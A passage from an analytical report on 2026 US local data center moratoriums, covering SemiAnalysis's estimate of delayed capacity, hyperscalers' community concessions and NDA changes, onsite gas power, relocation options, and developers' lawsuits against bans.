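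SemiAnalysis deliberately left a large Texas permit freeze out of its 2.3-gigawatt total. On September 21, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues the state's air and water permits, stopped issuing them to data centers. A state freeze doesn't belong in a count of local bans, but leaving it out means that 2.3 gigawatts understates the capacity held up by government restrictions of every kind. In their November article, Barkin and colleagues stood by the broad conclusion about local moratoriums but called a prolonged TCEQ freeze the biggest risk to their forecast.

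### Is 38 gigawatts the right comparison?

In its headline, Tom's Hardware compared the 2.3 gigawatts with the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. At face value, the comparison means the bans are holding up capacity equal to 6% of that year's additions.

Both numbers seem to be for the United States. SemiAnalysis expected about 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027 and 33.8 gigawatts in its top 20 US states (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, *Datacenters 2027*). A national total of 38 gigawatts falls between those figures.

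The dates are less likely to match. The post's figures, 21 gigawatts in moratorium areas and 2.3 gigawatts likely to be delayed, aren't limited to projects due in 2027. A developer who still lacked a local approval in October 2026 and hadn't cleared the land would need about 18 months of construction after getting it, so the project would finish in the spring of 2028 at the earliest. Some of the 2.3 gigawatts could be later phases of campuses already under construction, which have shorter schedules, but much of it was probably never due in 2027.

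In that case, the comparison overstates how much the local bans reduce the capacity arriving in 2027. The reduction could be close to zero. The comparison also leaves out their effect on 2028, when more of the delayed capacity was probably due. SemiAnalysis expected net additions of 62.2 gigawatts in the United States that year, and 2.3 gigawatts would be a little under 4% of that.

The 38 gigawatts may also be too high. The research firm IIR Energy expected a similar amount, about 37 gigawatts, but Business Report found that developers hadn't started clearing land for about 20 gigawatts of it by August 4. For that reason, the data firm SynMax expected completions only in the low 20s of gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, counted roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in its top 20 states as under construction by November. The disagreement matters for the audit too, because a developer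 who hasn't broken ground is more likely to need another local permit.

The bans' share would be even smaller with a larger estimate of total planned capacity. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) uses a project tracker from the data company Cleanview, whose percentages imply nearly 390 gigawatts of planned US capacity. The 2.3 gigawatts would be 0.6% of that, but many of those projects are too speculative for the comparison to mean much.

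The 21 gigawatts in restricted areas are a better basis for judging the moratoriums, because they come from the same audit and include only projects that a moratorium might affect. The resulting 11% is an estimate of how often being in a restricted area leads to a delay, weighted by project size.

### How far to trust the audit

SemiAnalysis sells its data to the industry it was judging. Its product page lists hyperscalers, chip and equipment vendors, and investors as buyers, and many of them would be glad to hear that the moratoriums don't matter much. The firm had also taken a side before it published the audit. In June, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputed a widely repeated claim that it traced to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues dismissed doubts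 about the buildout as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and said they were "very excited about 2027".

But the same customers pay to find out which projects will be late. SemiAnalysis advertises a quarterly comparison of the megawatts each operator promised with the megawatts it delivered, and an investor who relied on an overly optimistic forecast would lose money. The firm has also published bad news for its customers. In November, it cut its estimate of the computing revenue tied to Nvidia's accelerator shipments in 2028 by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The revision also included delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data center capacity that had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

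EconoTimes doesn't attribute the 5.8-gigawatt delay to local bans, so it doesn't contradict the audit. But it does show how quickly the firm's forecasts can change, since on November 1 Barkin and colleagues had described 2027 as "largely locked in". The difficulty of predicting construction schedules, even with good data, seems a stronger reason to doubt the 2.3 gigawatts than financial interest.

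People outside the firm also can't easily check its work. The September article and the later ones are for paying subscribers, and even they don't get the records for each site, because the firm sells the database separately. Local ordinances and building permits are mostly public, so a reporter who had the names of the three projects and a list of those SemiAnalysis considered safe could call the planning offices and test the result. Without those names, readers have to trust the analysts' judgment on questions that can be difficult even for a court, such as whether a developer has spent enough to have a vested right.

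Satellite images can show that a developer has poured foundations, and therefore probably has a building permit for that part of the campus, but they can't show whether the next phase needs a new site plan.

Thomas's analysis of Cleanview's data gives some independent support for the general finding. He used similar reasoning about the statewide pauses that newly elected governors had promised. Because the pledges were about new construction, he considered the 56.7 gigawatts already being built less exposed, but he expected many projects in those states that hadn't started construction to face delays. However, Thomas didn't audit local moratoriums, and Cleanview, too, sells data to the industry.

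The audit may have missed some moratoriums. Tom's Hardware said it covered more than 300, when The Information had counted over 500 bans and pauses. The audit may have used an older list or a narrower definition. If it missed 200 measures that covered as much planned capacity on average as the other 300, the planned capacity in restricted areas would be about 35 gigawatts instead of 21. If the same 11% of that were late, the delays would affect about 3.8 gigawatts. The real number would probably be lower, since many of the newest measures are in places where nobody has proposed a data center.

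The audit is also least informative about the bans' long-term effect in those places, because it covers existing plans and misses projects that developers would have proposed if the county had been open to them. SemiAnalysis detects some projects before they are announced by looking for companies buying up neighboring parcels, but it can't detect a developer who read about a moratorium and never bought the land.

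This gap probably doesn't matter much for the next two years. A developer who first considered a site in the summer of 2026 would have had to buy land, find power and win approvals before starting about 18 months of construction. Few such projects would have opened before 2029. The gap matters more in longer forecasts, so 2.3 gigawatts isn't a reliable estimate of how much capacity the industry will lose to the bans by the end of the decade.

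### Why the trackers' totals are larger

Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in three months. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that local moratoriums had delayed three projects. Both figures can be right because their sources, Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis, were counting different things.

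Data Center Watch's list includes projects in places without moratoriums, whereas SemiAnalysis asked only about projects in moratorium areas. If a council votes down a rezoning and never adopts a moratorium, the project belongs only in Data Center Watch's count.

SemiAnalysis looked at capacity that developers were still planning in September and October, so a project abandoned in March, for whatever reason, was probably not counted. The audit may therefore have found few delays partly because the most vulnerable projects were already gone. For the same reason, the 2.3 gigawatts don't include projects that a ban had already ended.

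Converting the dollar totals into gigawatts gives a rough estimate of the remaining gap. The cancelled projects that Heatmap counted in the first quarter came to $41.7 billion and 3.5 gigawatts, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 2.3 gigawatts in the audit would be worth about $27 billion. The $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted for the first half of the year would represent nearly 17 gigawatts, about seven times the figure in the audit.

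Relae's count for the third quarter suggests that the cause accounts for much of the difference. Zoning bans ended four of the 16 projects on its list. All 16 were worth $64 billion together, so four of average value would be worth $16 billion, or about 1.3 gigawatts at Heatmap's ratio. Because these projects were cancelled rather than delayed, they should be added to the audit's figure, assuming that SemiAnalysis hadn't already included any of them. That brings the total stopped or delayed by local bans to about 3.6 gigawatts.

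This estimate is very rough. It uses one quarter of cancellations, and announced values are often upper limits. It also leaves out developers who withdrew because they expected a moratorium. But even twice this estimate would be less than half of the 17 gigawatts implied by Data Center Watch's totals, which cover only the first half of the year.

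## What did developers offer to win local approval?

In Relae's count for the summer of 2026, local governments stopped more projects by rejecting them than by banning data centers, so a developer who avoids every moratorium may still have to win a council vote. In 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all offered the communities where they build more money or more openness. Microsoft made its main offers before the summer's surge of bans, and the other three made most of theirs afterwards.

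### Who offered what, and when

The earliest plan was Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). Two months later, in *Putting communities first* (2026), Microsoft also gave up nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments, contracts that bar officials from telling the public about a proposed project. In June, Amazon wrote to the state of Texas about covering its own electricity costs.

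Meta launched a $1 billion fund for data center communities in August, just after the number of local restrictions passed 500. CEO Mark Zuckerberg announced it in a letter about the future of AI, according to Bisnow's *Meta Launches $1B Fund For Data Center Communities* (2026). Amazon followed in October with a larger package and ended its nondisclosure agreements with government agencies, according to WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). Later that month, ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) and Yicai's *谷歌停止在数据中心项目中使用保密协议* (2026) reported changes at Google, which stopped using nondisclosure agreements in data center projects.

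| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Microsoft | Commitments on electricity, water, jobs, taxes and training | Microsoft |
| March 18 | Microsoft | End of NDAs with local governments | Microsoft |
| June | Amazon | Letter to Texas about covering its energy infrastructure costs | Amazon |
| By August 10 | Meta | $1 billion fund for host communities | Bisnow |
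| October 2 | Amazon | End of NDAs with government agencies; $1 billion community program | WSOC TV |
| By October 21 | Google | Full property tax on the land and buildings of new campuses; $1 billion for local programs by the end of 2027 | ABC News |
| By October 21 | Meta | Review of its use of NDAs | ABC News |
| By October 22 | Google | End of NDAs with local officials | Yicai |

Microsoft's January plan came before the summer's bans, so they can't explain it, although residents had already stopped dozens of projects in 2025. Cooter (2026), in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, expected people to see the later changes as a sign that protests were starting to work. The October offers came within weeks of the midterm elections, so the companies may have aimed them at candidates for governor as much as at town councils.

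### Electricity bills

Many residents fear that a data center will raise their power bills. A utility may have to build a substation or a transmission line to serve one, and state regulators decide how to divide the cost among the utility's customers. If the data center pays too little, households make up the difference.

Microsoft promised to ask utilities and regulators for rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. In Wisconsin, it supported a new rate for "Very Large Customers" that would charge them for the electricity and infrastructure they need. Once regulators approve such a rate, it binds every customer in the class, including companies that made no pledge. Where no such rate is in place, residents have to rely on Microsoft to keep asking and on regulators to agree. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted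 on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

Amazon says it fully pays for its own energy infrastructure, and it signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge earlier in 2026. But according to ABC News, several Senate Democrats concluded in an October report that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not cover the entire cost of the grid expansion their data centers need.

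A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills even if its owner pays for all the power lines it needs, because its added demand can raise the wholesale price for everyone on the grid when supply is short. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued in October that where prices are rising, the main cause is an outdated grid. InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report, contrasts his claim with an independent monitor's finding that data centers were the main cause of a 76% annual price rise on the largest US grid.

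New power plants would help with that problem. Microsoft has contracted to add 7.9 gigawatts of generation in the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, more than double the company's current consumption. But power plants can take years to build, and household bills may rise in the meantime.

Credits on household bills would compensate residents more directly. Barkin and colleagues reported that developers were now offering them, but the example they linked to is Australian. AirTrunk, which builds data centers to lease, offered the community A$37 million with its proposal for an A$3.7 billion data center in New South Wales. Microsoft's commitments and the US offers that ABC News described in October do not include credits. That same week, President Trump urged the companies to pay people and communities a "dividend" if they wanted their data centers to be popular.

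### Water, noise and exhaust

Microsoft's newest data centers circulate a cooling liquid in a closed loop instead of evaporating water. The company already uses this design in Wisconsin and Georgia, and says the design needs no drinking water for cooling. Microsoft also aims to improve "water-use intensity" by 40% by 2030 across all the data centers it owns. Intensity measures water use relative to activity, so total use can still rise. If intensity fell by 40% while activity doubled, Microsoft would use 20% more water.

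Microsoft also promised to return more water than it withdraws, within the same water districts. Some of its projects fix leaks in city pipes, which saves water that residents can use immediately. Others restore wetlands, which can recharge groundwater over many years but may not help a town with an immediate shortage.

The most concrete deal in Microsoft's plan is in Leesburg, Virginia, where it is funding more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements near its data center to keep the cost of serving the facility off local customers' bills. In Quincy, Washington, a dry farming area, Microsoft and the city built a utility that treats and reuses cooling water so that the data centers don't draw on local groundwater. These commitments are easier to check than a company-wide target because a town can inspect a pipe or a treatment plant. However, Microsoft gives no completion date for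 the Leesburg work and doesn't say who would pay if it ran over budget.

Amazon promised in October to disclose more about its data centers' energy and water use. Garman has defended the industry's record, saying that data centers directly consume only 0.5% of the water used by US industry. InternetUA reports that critics also count the water needed to generate electricity and make chips. For a council considering a project, the narrower question is whether the local wells and pipes can supply it.

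The companies have offered much less on noise. Microsoft's January commitments don't include it, although the company's community blog lists a post about testing to understand the noise at its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Firm noise limits tend to come from local ordinances, which officials can enforce.

Amazon's October package also included cleaner backup diesel generators. Garman said the generators rarely run outside mandatory tests. If so, cleaner ones would reduce air pollution only slightly. At some new sites, the gas-fired plants built to power the data centers are a larger source of exhaust. One planned Amazon data center in Texas has a permit to emit up to 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

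### Community funds and taxes

Community funds are meant to address the complaint that a town puts up with a data center while the benefits go elsewhere. The company usually decides how much to pay and for how long. A Meta spokesperson told Bisnow that the company's fund would create investments "shaped by local needs", but Meta had released few other details by August 11.

Zuckerberg's letter gave one example of what a data center can do for a town: $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Louisiana. Stan (2026), in *Meta pledged $1bn to towns. Its proof was a 1968 tax*, traced the money to a sales tax that dates from 1968. Any large construction project would presumably have generated the same kind of tax revenue, so the example is better evidence for the value of ordinary taxes than for that of a voluntary fund.

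It's also unclear how much of the money is new. ABC News reports that Amazon's $1 billion is for the coming years. According to InternetUA, Garman said Amazon had already directed over $1 billion to host communities in the past three years. If both reports are right, the new program is an increase only if Amazon spends the money in less than about three years or adds it to its existing spending. Google expects its investments in local programs to "reach" $1 billion by the end of 2027, which could include money it has already spent.

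The new sums are still far larger than some earlier ones. When Amazon announced it would invest at least $20 billion in Pennsylvania, it started a community fund there with $250,000, or one dollar for every $80,000 invested. Alongside a $10 billion investment in North Carolina, Amazon started a $150,000 fund in Richmond County that offers grants of up to $10,000.

Property tax can bring in much more, and it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, because a developer that gives up a tax break owes the full tax by law. Microsoft promised in January not to ask local governments for lower property tax rates, and Google promised in October to pay full property tax on the land and buildings of all its new campuses. As ABC News describes it, Google's promise doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions or the servers, which can be worth more than the buildings that house them.

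Microsoft cites Quincy as evidence of the taxes' value. It opened its first data center there in 2008 and has since built more than 20. County property tax revenue rose from roughly $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, and the city has a new medical center and a renovated high school. The share of residents in poverty fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Microsoft credits its data centers for the improvement, but US poverty also fell over those years, and Quincy is unusual in being a small farming town with so many data centers.

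### The end of nondisclosure agreements

Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that secrecy, through NDAs or purchases by anonymous shell companies, can help a developer get a better price for land, secure larger subsidies, or play one location off against another. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, developers have also argued that they need NDAs to avoid breaking insider trading rules. Presumably, they worry that an official could buy a company's shares before it announces a major project.

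In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had a nondisclosure agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*.

Pima County, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement with AWS in March 2023 for a development called Project Blue. The agreement barred the county from revealing even that the two were talking, unless AWS agreed in writing or public-records law required it. AZ Luminaria (2025) reported that if someone filed a records request, the county had to give the company ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block the release. The county also agreed not to tell its own staff the name of the data center's final user unless the law required it.

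Microsoft has gone furthest in undoing such agreements. It is contacting local governments to end its existing NDAs, although it will still try to keep trade secrets in permit applications out of public records. WSOC TV and ABC News both report that Amazon has decided to stop using NDAs with officials, whereas Cooter wrote that it would only "consider a moratorium" on them. The first account is probably right, since Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) links it to Amazon's own announcement. Novaknown adds that Amazon hasn't said whether it will release officials from agreements they have already signed.

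The new policies have a larger gap, because a promise by Amazon or Google about its own NDAs doesn't stop a leasing developer from asking a county to sign one. Hyperscalers often leave the early talks to another developer, who may use a code name and never mention the eventual tenant. Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue, told AZ Luminaria that it had no agreement in place with AWS. Microsoft's January commitments are similarly limited to data centers that it builds, owns and operates.

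Documents can also stay hidden without an NDA. In November, WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reported that many pages of Google's agreement with a water and sewer authority in Douglas County, Georgia, were blacked out. Google could have dropped the NDA and still asked for those redactions by claiming that the figures were trade secrets.

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills to ban nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Wisconsin's bill stalled, but its sponsor, state representative Clint Moses, told Wisconsin Watch (2026) that the state still needed it after Microsoft's change because local officials could keep signing NDAs with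 other companies.

### What the concessions cost

The community funds are small compared with what the companies spend on construction. Meta's $1 billion is about 0.7% of the $145 billion it expected to invest in 2026, and Meta will probably spread the money over several years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft projected more than $600 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, so all three $1 billion programs would come to about 0.5% of the total even if the companies spent all the money that year.

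The share might be somewhat higher for a single project. Heatmap's list of cancelled projects implies a cost of roughly $12 billion per gigawatt, so a 500-megawatt campus would cost about $6 billion. A community offer of 1%, like AirTrunk's, would add $60 million, and water and sewer works on the scale of Leesburg's would add $25 million, for a total of about 1.4% of the project's cost. This excludes grid upgrades, which could cost far more, and any higher price that landowners charge once they know who is buying.

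The time that conditions add depends mostly on when the developer starts working on them. A developer waiting years for power can finish a water study or redesign the cooling system in the meantime without delaying the opening. If the council asks for the same study at the final hearing, it may postpone the vote by months. Barkin and colleagues warned that meeting such conditions can be expensive and slow, but they worried much less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer who meets the conditions can build.

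### Do the offers change votes?

There is little good evidence on whether openness helps developers win approval. Microsoft's experience in Wisconsin suggests that it might. Mount Pleasant never signed an NDA with Microsoft and has approved 15 more of its data centers, to be built over the next ten years, according to the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel's *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*. Menomonie, also in Wisconsin, signed an NDA for a proposed data center and later put the project on hold. But Mount Pleasant already had a Microsoft campus, with about $7.3 billion committed to it, so openness may not have been the reason for the approvals.

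Other offers failed. Design changes didn't save Project Jarvis in Florida, and the prospect of large tax revenue didn't win over the council in Matthews, North Carolina. Meta had already invested in Lebanon and Jeffersonville, two Indiana cities expected to receive money from its new fund. Gerber (2026), in *Lebanon, Jeffersonville expected to receive part of $1B Meta campaign*, found that those investments had not slowed fierce opposition from residents.

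Offering money can make a developer look worse. Some critics call the payments "bribes", and a volunteer fire department in Oklahoma turned down $250,000 from Google. The refusal suggests that some local groups would rather go without the money than appear to support a data center. It is weak evidence of how a council would respond, because a fire department doesn't vote on zoning.

The trackers' published totals don't record what each developer offered, so they can't show whether the offers helped win approval. Data Center Watch's second-quarter count, repeated in EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (2026), covers months after Microsoft's pledges but before Meta's fund or Amazon's and Google's October offers. The count fell from the first quarter, but this is weak evidence about the effect of Microsoft's pledges, which covered only its own projects.

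A useful study would compare similar projects with and without concessions and account for how much opposition developers expected. Developers have reason to offer the most where they expect the strongest opposition, so the projects with the most generous offers could be approved least often even if the offers helped.

The offers probably work best with residents who object to a specific cost, such as a higher water bill. They are less likely to persuade those who don't want a large industrial building nearby or who distrust the companies. Brookings argues that some opposition reflects a wider loss of trust in AI and large technology companies, and that data centers are their most visible local presence.

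### What local officials can do with a pause

County officials have their own reasons to want more time. *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026), from the National Association of Counties, says that two years ago a data center might have looked like a gift to a county that needed economic growth. Officials now face angry crowds while trying to keep control over land use and weigh the tax revenue. They also often lack the information to judge a developer's promises.

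According to Brookings, that information is hard to get because independent researchers can't see companies' own data on construction and operations, so estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly. In Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to power a data center, a community organization began monitoring the pollution itself. A moratorium doesn't provide this information on its own. If a county pauses applications for twelve months and publishes nothing, residents will probably be just as opposed when it starts accepting them again.

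Brookings therefore wants officials to publish what they learn during a pause, and to use the time to hold town halls and negotiate community benefit agreements. In these contracts, a developer accepts specific obligations, such as paying for a new water main or reporting its water use every year, in return for local support. A town can sue a developer that breaks one, which it generally can't do over a promise in a blog post. Brookings also wants lawmakers to turn the companies' voluntary promises on electricity costs into enforceable rules, and points to the Ratepayer Protection Act, which had advanced in the House of Representatives by late July.

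Officials can get some of these concessions without a moratorium. In September 2025, Pima County began requiring that a company's name be made public before any county body votes on its project. The rule applies to leasing developers as well as hyperscalers, and the county adopted it a year before Amazon gave up its NDAs.

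## Could developers build elsewhere or have the bans overturned?

A developer who can't win a council vote by offering money or being more open can try another county, expand a campus that already has its approvals, or build abroad. Generating power onsite gives developers more places to choose from, because the project doesn't have to wait for the local utility. Some developers have stayed and sued the local government. A state legislature or Congress could also override the local rules.

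### Moving to a rural county

Most local restrictions are in metropolitan areas, but developers plan to build most new data centers outside them. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026), an analysis for the rural news outlet The Daily Yonder, found that 25% of nearly 700 local measures were in rural areas as of August. Developers planned to put two-thirds of new facilities in rural communities.

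The measures come from a list by FracTracker Alliance, which maps oil, gas, petrochemical and data center development. The list is longer than the counts of about 500 partly because it includes proposals. Local governments had enacted nearly 590 of the measures (84%), including 151 in rural areas. The rural share is about a quarter whether or not proposals are counted.

Tilton classifies whole counties as rural or metropolitan using federal definitions. A metropolitan county can contain a lot of farmland, so some measures counted as metropolitan may cover sites that look rural. The analysis also gives a small borough the same weight as a large county. In New Jersey, where every county is metropolitan, more than 25 municipalities had banned data centers by early August, according to Hayes (2026), in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*. Few of these municipalities would have had room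 for a gigawatt campus.

The finding fits SemiAnalysis's conclusion that most moratoriums miss the large projects, but the gap may not last. Metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for decades, so their residents had more time to organize. In June, Tilton and a colleague counted 129 Facebook groups fighting data centers in rural areas and 345 in metropolitan ones. Rural areas already had about 27% of the groups, even though development there was just starting to increase.

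Developers can't count on counties that now allow data centers to keep allowing them. Data Center Watch reported that by mid-September, a Kentucky county had become the first in the state to ban data center construction permanently. The same briefing cited an E&E News report that developers were reconsidering Florida amid "stark opposition". Project Jarvis had already failed there in February.

Some rural governments still want the projects. In the spring, the Box Elder County Commission in Utah voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center despite local protests, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). The site is more than twice the size of Manhattan.

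### Why a site is hard to replace

Land is usually easier to find than power. Most developers prefer to buy electricity from the local utility and look for places where it has some to spare, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). A utility with none to spare has to build power plants or lines, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. A request to connect to the grid is also generally tied to a location, so a developer who moves may have to go to the back of the queue.

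The developer RCM Hill said in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) that it had spent over 16 months and nearly $1 million on a site for a 1,235-megawatt data center in Hill County, Texas. The money went toward legal entitlements and the right to buy more than 800 acres at roughly $100,000 an acre. When the county adopted a moratorium in May, the developer feared losing its eligibility for Batch Zero, a planning process for grid connections run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid. Missing it could have delayed the project by a year or more, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

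Judging by the cancelled projects in Heatmap's data, a data center of that size would cost about $15 billion. Losing $1 million would hardly matter to a project that large, but losing 16 months of preparation and a place in the ERCOT process could mean losing a tenant.

A data center also needs high-capacity fiber, preferably along two separate routes so that one cut cable doesn't disconnect it. At a remote site, the developer may have to pay for many miles of new cable. Distance from users matters less for training a model than for answering requests quickly, so developers have more freedom in where they build training campuses.

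Taxes can also make it harder to move a project. Thirty-eight states offer data centers tax incentives, according to The Regulatory Review. A developer who moves to the next county usually keeps the state incentive but must renegotiate any local tax terms. Moving to another state is riskier than it was a year ago. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods, lists Arizona, Illinois and Ohio among the states that have frozen incentives.

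### Building a power plant at the data center

Developers can build where the grid can't supply enough power by generating electricity onsite. The largest example of 2026 is GW Ranch, an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, Texas, that Amazon acquired from the developer Pacifico Energy (Oladimeji, 2026, *Amazon Acquires 8,000-Acre Texas Site for Gas-Powered Data Center*). Permits allow 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of up to 7.65 gigawatts. CTV News reported that this is more than the capacity of any gas plant now operating in the United States. The research company Cleanview discovered Amazon's role in August by using satellite images to match three Amazon construction permits to the site.

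The main approval GW Ranch avoids is for a grid connection. In its public notice of the application, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) described a plant that would supply only the data centers on the site and would not connect to the grid. The developer therefore didn't have to wait for ERCOT to study the project or for a utility to build new lines.

In exchange, Pacifico needed air permits for a very large power plant. It applied for three: a general permit for new sources of pollution, one for major sources in areas with acceptable air quality, and one for greenhouse gases. A plant like this may also need a new gas pipeline, and an interstate pipeline requires federal approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains.

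In Texas, powering data centers with gas projects saved developers a lot of time for much of the year. Many such projects of up to 500 megawatts got their air permits within a month, according to Texas Standard's *Developer calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘largest power project’*. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 megawatts, at a data center outside San Antonio, and had its permit by January 14. But developers who chose this route came to depend on a single state agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which stopped issuing permits to data centers in September. GW Ranch already had its air permit by then.

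Data centers that generate power onsite are still subject to zoning, so a town with a moratorium can refuse them. Residents may object to them more because of the turbines' noise and exhaust. GW Ranch benefited from county support as much as from its power supply. Power Technology reported that Pecos County's economic development director endorsed the project as a way to diversify the local economy.

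Amazon didn't say it had chosen the site to escape local opposition. Its spokesperson said the new power generation "won’t raise electricity costs for Texas families" and that the campus would switch to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow". The second remark suggests that the wait for a grid connection was the problem, and that Amazon sees the gas plant as a temporary way to start sooner.

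Other companies have made similar plans. Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement to buy power from a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant that Chevron is building in neighboring Reeves County, according to E&E News' *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. A 9.2-gigawatt plant is planned in Ohio with SoftBank's involvement, but it would also connect to the grid.

Lawson and colleagues cite a Cleanview analysis that found onsite power in the plans for 25% of proposed data center capacity. By mid-2026, only 2 gigawatts of onsite generation were running, or 2.2% of what companies had announced. That implies about 90 gigawatts of announced plants, many of which will probably never be built.

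### Expanding approved sites and building abroad

A developer with an approved campus may be able to expand it without going before a new council. At Fermi America's Project Matador, outside Amarillo, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality gave final approval for 90 gas turbines in February 2026, and a month later Fermi asked to add another 5 gigawatts of generation, according to *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026). E&E News put the capacity already approved at more than 5 gigawatts, so the request would roughly double it.

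Fermi's request was probably not a response to the local bans. It came months before the summer's surge, and the company had announced plans for 11 gigawatts of onsite power in June 2025. Microsoft's existing campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, also explains its expansion there better than the bans do.

Expanding an approved site has limits too, because the site may not have enough power or water for more buildings. Only companies that secured large sites early can expand this way, which gives hyperscalers an advantage over developers looking for their first site.

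There is much less evidence that the bans have pushed projects abroad. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service warned that developers could build in other countries, but it cited a shortage of electricity in the United States as the reason. No cancelled project with a known history is reported to have moved overseas.

A new data center abroad is weak evidence of relocation on its own, because hyperscalers build in other countries to serve customers there. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 imply about 12 gigawatts of new capacity outside the United States even if no project moved. Showing that a ban caused a move would require a company to say so, or at least to cancel a US site and start a similar project abroad soon afterwards.

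### On what grounds can a developer sue?

A developer can argue that the local government had no authority to adopt the moratorium. Cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them, and Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that these powers differ by state. Laws in New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly allow moratoriums on development, for up to a year in Minnesota. Courts in Louisiana and the attorney general in New York have relied on the general power to protect health and welfare. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2001, so a moratorium that would survive this challenge in Minnesota could fail in Pennsylvania.

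Even where a local government has the authority to impose a moratorium, it usually has to follow a set procedure. It generally has to explain why it needs the time, set an end date and show a valid public purpose. A developer can challenge a moratorium that fails to meet any one of these requirements.

Developers with an application or permit may claim a vested right to continue under the old rules. Others rely on "deemed approval", the automatic approval some states grant when officials miss the deadline to act on an application.

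The remaining claims are constitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a rule that destroys a property's value can count as a taking. But the US Supreme Court decided in 2002, in a case about Lake Tahoe, that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Courts have to weigh its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Local governments can reduce the risk by keeping a moratorium short and exempting existing applications, according to Columbia Law School. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reported that developers have also argued that moratoriums violate due process because councils wrote them to target their projects.

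### How the 2026 cases have gone

The **Hill County** developer got the fastest result. RCM Hill sued for $100 million, and on June 4 the county commissioners voted unanimously to end the moratorium, about three weeks after adopting it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the moratorium appeared to be the first on data centers by a Texas county. The county's legal position was unusually weak. According to the complaint, County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county's governing body, had called the proposal "illegal" at the meeting where the commissioners approved it. The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist for data center developers, which Brassell believed was easier to defend legally.

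Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reported that a state judge exempted a developer from a moratorium in Chatham County, North Carolina. The developer had spent $11 million on plans for a 750-megawatt project when the county adopted the one-year moratorium in February. It sued in April, arguing that the county had violated the state's law on moratoriums (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*). The project would be used for cryptocurrency mining, so the ruling did not free any planned AI capacity.

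Developers' most important defeat came from the Supreme Court of Ohio on October 20. Bristolville 25 Developer had bought land in the village of Lordstown and submitted a draft site plan for four data centers in October 2025, when the village still allowed them. The next day, officials told the company that a ban was pending. The council adopted the ban two weeks later, then replaced it with a moratorium that now runs through the end of 2026.

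Bristolville asked the court to order Lordstown to review the plan under the old rules. It relied on a 1960 decision that secures a builder's right to a permit once the builder applies for it. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously refused because a site plan review in Lordstown is only a step toward applying for a zoning permit, and Bristolville had not yet applied for one.

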